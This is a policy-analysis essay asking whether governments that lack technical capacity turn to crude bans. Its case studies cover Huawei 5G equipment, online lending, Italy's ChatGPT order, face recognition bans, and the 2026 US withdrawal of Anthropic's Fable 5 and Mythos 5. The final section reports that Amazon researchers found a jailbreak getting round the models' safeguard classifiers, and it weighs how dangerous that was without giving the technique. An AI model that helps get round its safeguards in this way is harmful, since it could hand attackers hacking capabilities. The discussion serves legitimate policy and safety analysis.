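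Inaction can also last. A companion article, *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), concludes that politicians with a weak bureaucracy are trapped, because they have little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or the courts. Sisak and Swank reach a similar result in a model based on trust. Officials who expect politicians to reject their proposals put little effort into them, so politicians are right to reject them. The same country could equally well end up with officials who work hard on proposals and politicians who adopt those proposals even when they cannot judge them.

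Contrary to premise 5, other governments with weak administrations adopt very elaborate laws. *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* (Pritchett, 2019) describes developing countries that copied "best practice" from states with far more capable administrations. These countries lacked the skills to carry out the imported laws, and trying to do so made those skills harder to build.

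The EU is not a developing country, but its AI Act fits this description better than it fits premise 5, because it is a long, detailed law with a small technical staff to enforce it. The premise could still hold if an elaborate law with few enforcers works like a crude one in practice, because officials rely on the firms' own reports. That is plausible, but it narrows the claim, since missing capacity would then explain how governments enforce their rules but little about the text that legislators pass.

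### Rival explanations and what they predict

A regulator that lacks capacity may still write a crude rule for some other reason. If lack of capacity is the cause, regulators with more capacity should write more precise rules for the same product, and officials should replace a crude rule once they learn to test the products it covers. Within one country, crude rules should be most common for the products that are hardest to test. We would expect different patterns if the rule had another cause.

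| Rival explanation | What it predicts that the capacity explanation does not |
|---|---|
| Urgency | Well-staffed regulators also choose crude rules just after an incident, and relax them later without having hired anybody |
| Public distrust | The crudest rules fall on the products people fear most, and survive after officials have tested those products and found them safe |
| Industry lobbying | Exemptions follow influence, and the rule hurts newcomers or foreign rivals more than established firms with equally risky products |
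| Missing legal authority | Officials who understand a system well still use a crude power, and a new power leads to a finer rule with no new staff |
| Moral objection | The permitted level is zero, and supporters of the ban show no interest in a test that would let safer versions through |

Glaeser and Shleifer considered two of these rival explanations before turning to enforcement costs. Economists had often explained limits on quantity as the work of established firms that wanted to keep competitors out. That explanation cannot account for hunting seasons or Sunday closing, which affect everybody in the market equally. Moral disapproval can explain why a government bans something, but pollution and hunting rules allow a limited amount. Both arguments can be applied to AI policy. For example, the EU's ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material is not evidence either way about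 capacity, because legislators would have wanted it however many engineers they employed.

Lobbying deserves more attention than those examples give it. In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) compared the official steps, time and cost of starting a business in 85 countries. Countries with heavier regulation had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better public or private goods. They took this as support for the view that such rules benefit the politicians and officials who run them. Guha and colleagues raise a related concern that AI licences could protect the large developers that can afford to comply. A licensing scheme that hardly tests anything might therefore look like the result of a regulator's ignorance when its backers wanted it that way.

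Legal authority is easier to check because the powers are on the public record. Ho and colleagues argue that existing American law already supplies the mandate and authority for more rigorous evaluation of AI. If they are right, missing authority explains less than agencies might suggest. But the laws they rely on concern performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement. These laws apply more readily to systems that a government buys or runs than to a private developer's unreleased model, where the government does lack authority.

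Urgency and distrust are the hardest explanations to distinguish from missing capacity, because all three tend to occur together. After an alarming incident, officials have little time, the public is frightened and nobody in government understands the system yet. What officials do a year or two later is more informative than their first response. If they lift a ban on schedule without having learned anything new about the product, they were probably responding to urgency, whereas replacing the ban with a testing requirement after building a laboratory fits the capacity explanation much better.

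Some of the rival explanations for crude rules may also explain the shortage of technical capacity. Companies that dislike inspection can lobby against an agency's budget as well as its rules, and legislators who distrust regulation can keep its technical staff small. Low capacity and crude rules would then occur in the same countries, and a researcher comparing countries might conclude that the first caused the second when politics had caused both. Better evidence comes from cases in which capacity changed for an unrelated reason, or in which two regulators with different capacity faced the same product under similar political pressure.

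## Bans after inspection failed: Huawei equipment and online lending

In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. This damaged the British government's ability to inspect Huawei's equipment, and two months later Britain banned the company from its 5G mobile networks. An outside event had reduced a government's technical capacity and a cruder rule followed, which is close to the kind of evidence needed to show that gaps in capacity lead to blunt regulation. Peer-to-peer lending, in which websites match savers with borrowers, allows a comparison between countries. Britain and China both let the business grow but supervised it very differently, and only China eventually closed every platform.

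### How Britain inspected Huawei's equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. The government controlled the most important parts of its work, although the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and its budget was agreed with Huawei. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chose which products the centre examined, and it vetted the centre's staff to the standard of the intelligence services. The NCSC's chief executive chaired a board that oversaw the centre from 2014, and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

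The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes the centre's work. Each year the phone companies, the NCSC and the centre ranked Huawei's products by risk, and an NCSC technical director approved the list. Huawei supplied the hardware and source code. Analysts searched each product for weaknesses and built copies of the phone companies' networks to see how the products behaved together. They sent their findings to the phone companies, the NCSC and Huawei's developers. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 in 2017. It had 38 staff at the end of 2018, slightly more than the EU's AI Office had for evaluating models in August 2026, and they dealt with a single supplier.

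Reading source code is useful only if the equipment runs that same code. Software tools turn source code into a binary, the form a machine can run, and the equipment in British networks ran Huawei's binaries. The centre wanted to build each product from the source code itself and compare the result with the binary in use. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* reported that Huawei could not reliably do this even for its own products, because its build process was not repeatable. After a lot of work, Huawei and the centre managed it for one product, but British phone companies could not install that version because their networks lacked other software it needed. Analysts later traced the problem to cluttered build computers and outdated tools, some of which produced different results from the same input. A government that tests an AI model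 would face a similar problem if the developer submitted one version and sold another.

The board's verdicts became less favourable. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre's work provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 it could offer "only limited assurance" of this, and in 2019 it repeated the phrase and added that Huawei had made no material progress. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies in 2018, many of them basic mistakes such as default passwords. It also compared two major versions of the software for a 4G base station and found that the newer one, which was meant to include all of Huawei's improvements, still had a significant number of major defects. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering,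 which the board called "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities".

Although the assurance was "limited", the NCSC took the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working. Inspectors knew which products were weak and why, and they could tell ministers that they did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. However, they could not rule out a hidden backdoor, particularly while they were unable to match the source code to the binaries.

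### From a cap to a ban

In January 2020, despite two years of limited assurance, the government restricted Huawei's role in 5G rather than banning the company. According to *The Security of 5G* (2020), a report by the House of Commons Defence Committee, the government kept Huawei away from sensitive sites and out of the core of the network, where the most sensitive functions are. It also limited Huawei to 35% of the access network, which connects phones to the core through masts and base stations. This cap was meant to avoid dependence on Huawei while leaving phone companies a choice of suppliers. The NCSC acknowledged that the 35% figure was a judgement, not a scientific calculation. It also told the committee that cyber security alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely.

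The January policy depended on inspection. A supplier the government considered high-risk could sell in Britain only under a plan that the NCSC had designed and oversaw. The NCSC had agreed just one such plan, with Huawei, and the Banbury centre was a fundamental part of it. Technical capacity therefore gave ministers a middle option between a ban and free entry, as the capacity argument predicts.

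American sanctions then tested that option twice. The first round, in May 2019, restricted Huawei's access to American components. Huawei used its stockpiles and replaced many of them with its own designs. By December the centre had begun to examine the modified products, and the NCSC judged that it could manage the changes. The second round, in May 2020, restricted the use of American technology to design or manufacture Huawei's chips, including outside the United States. Nearly all chipmakers rely on such technology.

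According to the NCSC's analysis, the second round of sanctions created a legal problem and a technical problem for inspection. The centre was legally part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was itself under sanctions, so Huawei might no longer be allowed to send it equipment or code. The NCSC was already working with Huawei on a solution to the legal problem. Huawei would also have to rebuild its products around unfamiliar chips, or develop new chips with untested tools. The centre would then have to examine the tools as well as the products, and it could not hire specialists fast enough. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely challenging and might be impossible.

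On 14 July the government announced its new policy in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. The policy follows the NCSC's reasoning more closely for some equipment than for the rest.

| Huawei equipment | NCSC's position, July 2020 | Government's decision, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New 5G equipment, redesigned because of the sanctions | Inspection may never give enough confidence | No purchases after 31 December 2020 |
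| 5G equipment already in networks | The existing safeguards still cover it | Removal by the end of 2027 |
| New equipment for full-fibre broadband | Assurance is uncertain, but only one other major supplier exists | Purchases to end after a transition of up to two years |

The loss of inspection explains the ban on new 5G equipment well, but it doesn't explain why phone companies also had to remove equipment that the centre had been able to examine. The NCSC had warned that replacing all of Huawei's equipment quickly would be more dangerous than keeping it. Setting the deadline seven years away avoided most of that danger. Ministers could reasonably worry that later sanctions would stop Huawei from repairing its older products, but that worry is more about supply than inspection.

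The NCSC was also unsure that it could vouch for Huawei's new fibre broadband equipment, but it accepted the risk for a time because a ban would have left the UK with one major supplier. A government that cannot inspect a product will find it much easier to ban if another company sells a substitute.

The government estimated that the ban would bring the total delay to 5G to two or three years and the total cost to as much as £2 billion, up from a year and roughly £1.5 billion under the January restrictions. BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, thought it could absorb the extra cost within the £500 million it had already set aside. The ban also risked reducing the number of major 5G suppliers from three to two. James Sullivan, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told the committee that this could increase overall cyber risk, since a fault in one supplier's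 products would affect more of the country.

### Did diplomatic pressure decide the matter?

Critics of the official account argue that Britain gave in to Washington and used the NCSC's analysis as a pretext. They have some evidence. The Observer, a British newspaper, reported that officials had privately told Huawei that the ban was partly "geopolitical" and might be revisited if Donald Trump lost the presidency (reprinted in Taipei Times, 2020). Bloomberg's *U.K. Told Huawei That U.S. Pressure Contributed to Ban* noted that the Observer had not explained how it got the information, but also that Trump said he had personally intervened. A commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, began "Score one for the Trump administration."

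The order of events weakens this argument. American pressure was already strong in January, when Britain decided to let Huawei stay, and a letter from 42 American lawmakers soon afterwards did not change the decision. The government ordered a new review only after the May sanctions. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* pointed out that the NCSC had changed its view of whether Huawei could still function as a supplier, not its view of China's intentions.

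But the sanctions were themselves a form of pressure. If the American government could make Huawei's products impossible to vouch for, it did not need to persuade the NCSC that Huawei was hostile. The NCSC also expected Washington to keep adjusting the sanctions until they worked. LBC's *Change of US president will not see Huawei ban reversed* (2020) reported that Ciaran Martin, who had run the NCSC until August, told MPs in September that Britain had to be "mindful" of America's power over the technology available to other countries. Diplomatic pressure is hard to separate from the loss of inspection in this case, because the pressure caused the loss.

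If lost inspection were the only reason for the ban, ministers should have been willing to reconsider once inspection recovered, which it partly did. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the centre moved on 1 November 2020 to a separate company that was not under sanctions, which removed the legal obstacle. During 2020 Huawei also supplied eight product builds whose source code the centre could link to the finished product, and it promised to do the same for all the network products it sold in Britain. The ban stayed in place after these changes and after Trump lost the US election in November 2020.

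This doesn't prove that the official reason was false. The redesigned chips remained a problem, and the HCSEC Oversight Board still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. But in July the government had promised an "irreversible path" to removing Huawei before anybody could know whether the redesigned equipment would pass inspection. The NCSC, by contrast, had said it would keep its advice under review. Most plausibly, the loss of inspection explains when the policy changed and why it covered new equipment, while politics and the phone companies' need for a firm plan explain why ministers made it permanent.

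### The American exclusion and its cost

The United States excluded Huawei without ever having had a centre like the one in Banbury. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, barred carriers from spending its subsidies on equipment from companies it considered a threat to national security. In March 2020, two months before the sanctions that changed Britain's policy, a new law required the FCC to list such equipment and set up a fund to replace it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fund was at first for small carriers with no more than two million customers.

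Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, leaving the fund $3.08 billion short. Congress authorised the rest in December 2024. The FCC borrowed it from the Treasury in March 2025 and repaid the loan in September 2026, partly with proceeds from a radio spectrum auction (FCC, 2026). The work has also been slow. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reported that carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects by June 2026, up from 13 in December 2025.

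These figures are not directly comparable with Britain's £2 billion. The American programme pays certain carriers to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, while the British estimate covers 5G across the whole industry. The figures still show that the cost of a ban depends heavily on how much equipment is already installed.

Britain could inspect Huawei's products and began with a cap, while the United States could not and went straight to exclusion. The American decision is weak evidence that missing capacity leads to bans, because American intelligence agencies had plenty of skilled staff, money and computing power. They lacked standing access to Huawei's source code, but there is little sign that Washington wanted it. American officials also disagreed with the NCSC on a technical point. Robert Strayer, a senior cyber security official at the State Department,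 rejected any distinction between the core of a 5G network and its edge. If he was right, Britain's compromise would have failed however well the centre examined the code. The American decision may belong with export limits on encryption, as a blunt rule from a government with ample expertise.

### Online lending in China

On a peer-to-peer lending platform, savers lend to strangers through a website that selects the borrowers and collects the repayments. To judge whether a platform is sound, a supervisor must know whether the borrowers exist, whether they are repaying and where the savers' money is. Finding this out requires access to the platform's records and enough people to check them, but not advanced engineering.

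China's first online lending platform opened in 2007, and for eight years no national regulator was responsible for the business. A company could start a platform with little more than an ordinary business registration. Officials welcomed the sector because state-owned banks lent little to small firms and households. In July 2015 the central bank and nine other government bodies issued guidelines that put the banking regulator in charge, but detailed rules only came a year later.

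By then the largest fraud, Ezubao, was over. The platform opened in 2014 and stopped operating in December 2015, when police began to investigate it. The state news agency Xinhua reported early in 2016 that Ezubao had taken more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion) from around 900,000 people. A former manager said that about 95% of its investment projects were fake. A supervisor could probably have discovered this within days by telephoning a sample of the supposed borrowers. Staff had buried account books, which police had to recover with excavators.

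The rules of August 2016 were fairly precise. Platforms could introduce lenders to borrowers but could not pool savers' money or guarantee returns. They had to keep clients' money with a bank, limit how much each person could borrow and register with the local authorities. The national regulator shared supervision with provincial governments, whose finance offices often had few staff and were also trying to attract financial companies to their regions. Officials repeatedly postponed the registration that was meant to separate sound platforms from unsound ones.

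Many platforms failed in the summer of 2018, and savers who had lost money tried to protest in Beijing. From the end of that year, officials stopped trying to sort the platforms and began to close them, although some could convert into small-loan companies. In November 2020 Liu Fushou, the banking regulator's chief lawyer, announced that the number of active platforms had fallen from a peak of about 5,000 to zero. Guo Shuqing, the regulator's chairman, had said in August that savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, about 16 times what Ezubao had collected. The final loss was smaller because the authorities kept recovering money from borrowers and platform owners.

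### Online lending in Britain

Britain's industry was older. Zopa, usually described as the world's first peer-to-peer lender, opened there in 2005. The leading platforms asked the government to regulate them, partly to keep out firms that might damage their reputation. In April 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, began regulating the sector. New platforms needed its permission to operate, while existing ones could continue under interim permission until the FCA had assessed them. Platforms had to hold some capital, keep clients' money separate from their own, explain the risks and plan how borrowers would keep repaying if the platform closed.

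The FCA's supervision did not prevent every failure or ensure that authorised platforms made good loans. Lendy, a platform that financed property development, collapsed in May 2019 with more than £160 million of loans outstanding, less than a year after the FCA had fully authorised it.

Even so, the FCA responded with narrower rules rather than a ban. Since December 2019, platforms have had to check that new investors understand the risks, and inexperienced investors may put no more than 10% of their investable assets into such loans. Platforms that set prices or choose loans for investors must also meet stricter risk-management requirements. The 10% limit is a little blunt, since it applies equally to good and bad platforms, but it caps investors' losses and lets platforms keep operating. Several of the largest platforms later stopped taking money from ordinary savers for commercial reasons,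 so the British industry shrank without being ordered to close.

### How far capacity explains the difference

The number of platforms affected how well each country could supervise them. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper yearly inspection takes two examiners a month. Fifty platforms would then need about eight full-time examiners, and 5,000 would need more than 800. Britain had dozens of platforms and China had thousands, so inspecting to the same standard would have taken perhaps a hundred times as many people in China. Part of this gap reflects the countries' sizes, but much of it comes from China's decision to let anybody open a platform. Requiring a licence from the start would have kept the number closer to what officials could inspect.

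In online lending, legal authority mattered at least as much as technical capacity. Before 2016, a Chinese examiner who suspected a platform had no dedicated rules to enforce against it, and hiring more examiners would not have changed that. Once the rules existed, the shortage of people and reliable data mattered more, because officials had to find the sound platforms among thousands of doubtful ones. Closing them all was much easier to enforce, for the reason in Glaeser and Shleifer's model: anyone can see whether a lending website is still open, while a fake loan takes work to detect.

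Other causes pushed China towards closure. Many savers believed that the state would rescue them if a platform failed, so each collapse became a political problem for the government. The government had begun a wider campaign against risky lending in 2017 and would probably have restricted the platforms even with better supervisors. Fraud was far more common than in Britain. If most platforms were unsound by 2018, closing them all was not especially blunt, although years of weak supervision had helped to create that situation. Limited capacity probably better explains why China could not save the sound platforms than why the government wanted the sector to shrink.

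### When the ban arrives

Britain banned purchases of Huawei equipment 60 days after the sanctions that disrupted inspection. It could act quickly because the NCSC already knew the products well and could identify which future ones it would not be able to vouch for. The ban therefore kept phone companies from installing most of the doubtful equipment.

In China, 13 years passed between the opening of the first online lending platform and the closure of the last. Officials did not routinely inspect the platforms, so there was no single moment when oversight failed and no early measure of how bad the industry had become. They learned mainly from collapses. By the time they acted, millions of people had money in the platforms, and closing a platform did not return it.

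The delay also affects what a government can do afterwards. The Banbury centre continued to examine Huawei's older equipment after the ban, so Britain still had people who could have assessed a redesigned product if ministers had been willing to consider one. China closed all its online lending platforms, so its supervisors had none left on which to improve their supervision.

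## Orders to withdraw or ban AI systems

Governments have sometimes ordered AI companies to withdraw systems that people were already using. The two best-known orders, against ChatGPT in 2023 and against two Anthropic models in 2026, each kept a product off the market for less than a month. Because the bans were so short, the governments probably had not firmly concluded that the products were too dangerous to sell.

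Officials ban AI systems for at least three reasons. Legislators may consider a use wrong however well the system works. Officials may be unable to check whether a system is safe. They may also use a ban to pressure a company into handing over information or changing its product. The easiest way to tell which reason applies is to ask what would persuade officials to lift the ban.

| Kind of ban | What would end it | Example |
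|---|---|---|
| On principle | Legislators change their view of what is acceptable | The EU's ban on social scoring |
| For want of inspection | Officials find a reliable way to examine the system | Britain's ban on new Huawei 5G equipment |
| As leverage | The company answers questions or makes concessions | Italy's order against ChatGPT |

Missing technical capacity directly explains only the bans that regulators impose because they cannot inspect a system. It is less closely linked to bans used as leverage. Officials who already have access to a system have less need to threaten a company to get it, but they may still want the company to change something.

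### Practices that the EU forbids on principle

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids, among other things, scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting crimes purely from a person's profile or personality, and building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A firm that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

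Better testing would not remove the reasons for most of these bans. People who object to social scoring would probably object more to an accurate score than to a careless one. The ban on reading emotions is a mixed case. Legislators doubted that the technology works reliably across individuals and cultures, but they also pointed to the power that employers and schools hold over the people they would be watching. The second reason would still apply if tests showed that the technology worked perfectly.

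The detail in the rule on live face recognition by police shows that legislators could write something more precise than a ban. Police may use the technology in public places to search for certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance.

A ban based on principle can still take technical capacity to enforce. Article 5 also forbids manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An official can recognise a social scoring scheme from its paperwork, but would need records of conversations, and probably experiments, to show that a chatbot manipulates its users. Glaeser and Shleifer's assumption that breaches of a ban cost nothing to find does not hold for a rule like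 this.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante objected that the company had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for gathering so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and that nothing stopped young children from using it although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13.

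Officials could establish most of this without inspecting the model. Anyone could open an account and see that OpenAI did not ask their age, and a lawyer could read the privacy policy. The Garante knew little about how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, but European data protection law requires the company to show that its processing of personal data is lawful.

In April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT, and could no longer cite its contract with users to justify training. It had to let people object to the use of their data for training and ask for false statements about them to be corrected, or for the data to be deleted if correction was technically impossible. New and returning users had to confirm their age, with stronger checks to follow, and OpenAI had to pay for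 a publicity campaign. ChatGPT became available again on 28 April, after about four weeks.

Nobody had to test the model to meet these conditions. The Garante used the ban as leverage to obtain explanations and new procedures. Other European authorities enforced the same law and had no better access to ChatGPT, but none of them blocked it. They set up a joint task force instead. Missing capacity alone therefore cannot explain the Italian order.

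The ban on ChatGPT took few resources for the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to impose, but people could get around it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with others in Europe and found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days. It then recovered as more people in Italy used tools that bypass such blocks.

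OpenAI had made concessions within a month of the emergency order, but the formal case took nearly 21 months to produce a fine. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, not being open enough with users, failing to report the data breach and lacking age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. A regulator with few engineers and an uncertain legal case could reasonably conclude that a short ban is its most effective tool.

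But a ban gives a regulator leverage only over a company that wants access to the market. In January 2025 the Garante sent questions to the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, another chatbot. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. It had followed the same procedure with OpenAI, but this time it did not get the information it had asked for.

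### Police face recognition in American cities

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer, then Boston in 2020 and Minneapolis in 2021. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public.

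The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, had tested face recognition products for years and published the results, so a lack of testing doesn't explain these bans. In December 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms. When comparing two photographs, many of them wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Opponents of the technology used these results, so public technical capacity probably made bans more likely.

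San Francisco's supervisors also had a finer rule available. Their ordinance banned only face recognition outright, and let the police acquire other surveillance tools if the supervisors approved a policy for using them. The supervisors banned face recognition on principle, on the ground that its danger to civil rights substantially outweighed its claimed benefits, although worries about accuracy helped the ban's supporters. The ban was also harder to enforce than it looked. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring police forces to run searches for them.

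Some places later relaxed their bans. New Orleans banned police from using face recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, during a rise in murders, its council allowed officers to use it when investigating violent crimes. Vermont had made an exception in 2021 for investigations of child sexual exploitation. No new test of the technology prompted either change.

Virginia is a better case for the capacity argument. A 2021 law stopped local police from using face recognition unless the state legislature had authorised it. In 2022 legislators instead allowed them to use products that had scored at least 98% accuracy in a relevant NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. Virginia could write that rule only because NIST, a federal laboratory, already ran the test. NIST had been running it before the 2021 ban too, so the test did not prevent a blunt rule, but it gave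 legislators a precise alternative once they wanted one. A high score on good photographs is still weak evidence of how well officers will do with a blurred frame from a shop camera.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber security, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to develop classified benchmarks, which are secret sets of test tasks, to measure how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

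Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) reports that negotiations shortened the review period from an initial 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises a mandatory licence or government clearance for new models.

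Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order divided testing among national security bodies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Within days, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the order. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous.

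The government had already been able to examine these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the US government, Britain's AI institute and several private groups had helped to test them for thousands of hours in total. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cited a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that officials had told Anthropic to expect the release to be the new order's first test case.

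The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

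At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. A source at the company told Axios that the officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, access to either model. The stated concern was that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models' capabilities.

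The restriction covered citizens of allied as well as hostile countries, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials had wanted to keep dangerous abilities from hostile states, but they restricted access by nationality, which is easier to define than danger. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on a public website, so by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone, including the American citizens whom the order allowed to use them.

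### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many less capable models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could reproduce it. These included Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to limit what attackers could do.

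Anthropic had a stake in the matter because it had filed confidentially to go public and wanted its product back on sale. Anyone with Amazon's report and access to the same models can repeat Anthropic's comparison, which makes it more useful than a bare assurance, but the company chose what to compare. A source quoted by Fox Business gave a much more alarming account, saying the bypass unlocked the restricted model's full hacking abilities.

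Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic on this point. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a reviewer chosen by both sides. CyberScoop, a cyber security news site, found other specialists who doubted that anyone had reached dangerous new capabilities.

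Officials still had grounds for concern. The Center for AI Safety observes that Anthropic had said the model was too risky to release without safeguards. If people could easily remove those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose much the same risk. One narrow bypass does not prove that they could, but there might have been a wider one that nobody had yet found.

Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both its original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders have only the company's account of that opinion.

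### The settlement and the release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the two sides negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

Under the terms in Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

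Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Separately, the company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, some computing power, and staff to work with the testers.

Nobody expected these changes to make Fable 5 impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic says that this is probably unachievable for any model, and many independent specialists agree. The government therefore ended the ban once it had a fix for one bypass and promises about access and reporting, even though the general danger remained. The ban may have started as a substitute for inspection, but the government lifted it in return for concessions, as it would a ban used as leverage.

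The government treated OpenAI's next model more gently. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, starting a limited preview the next day and telling the government who was taking part, but objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. It released the model publicly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

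The two cases are worth comparing because the same administration handled two very capable models within a month, and its testers cannot have improved much in the two weeks between them. OpenAI had shown officials its plans before the launch, so they could ask for a delay instead of a recall. The company had also just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

### Why officials chose an export ban

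Some evidence suggests that the government could not judge quickly how serious the bypass was. Sources told Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that officials were struggling to keep up with the technology, and that this and personality clashes led them to use a "blunt instrument". The classified benchmarks were not due until August. Anthropic notes that companies and governments had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. It has since proposed one that scores how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it enables, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

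The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that the safeguards could be removed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. But Anthropic had said at launch that some bypasses would work. Whether to withdraw the model depended more on how much an attacker would gain from this bypass, and finding that out required running the same tasks on other models. A skilled team with access to those models could probably have made a first comparison over a weekend. There is no public sign that the government did so before it sent the letter.

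It could still have been reasonable to act before the answer was known. If a bypass might help attackers break into banks or power stations, going without a chatbot for a few days is a modest sacrifice for certainty. That argument better supports a short pause with a stated test for ending it than an open-ended licence requirement.

Another reading is that the government had people who could judge the matter but did not rely on them. CAISI was small, but it had worked with Anthropic on testing models for nearly two years. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other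 departments had not reviewed the decision, because the law did not require it.

Kessler's answer leaves open whether CAISI assessed Amazon's report before the letter went out, but more engineers would have made little difference either way. If CAISI did assess it, and thought as highly of the safeguards as Anthropic says, senior officials overruled their own testers. If nobody asked CAISI, the fault lay in how the government organised its decision.

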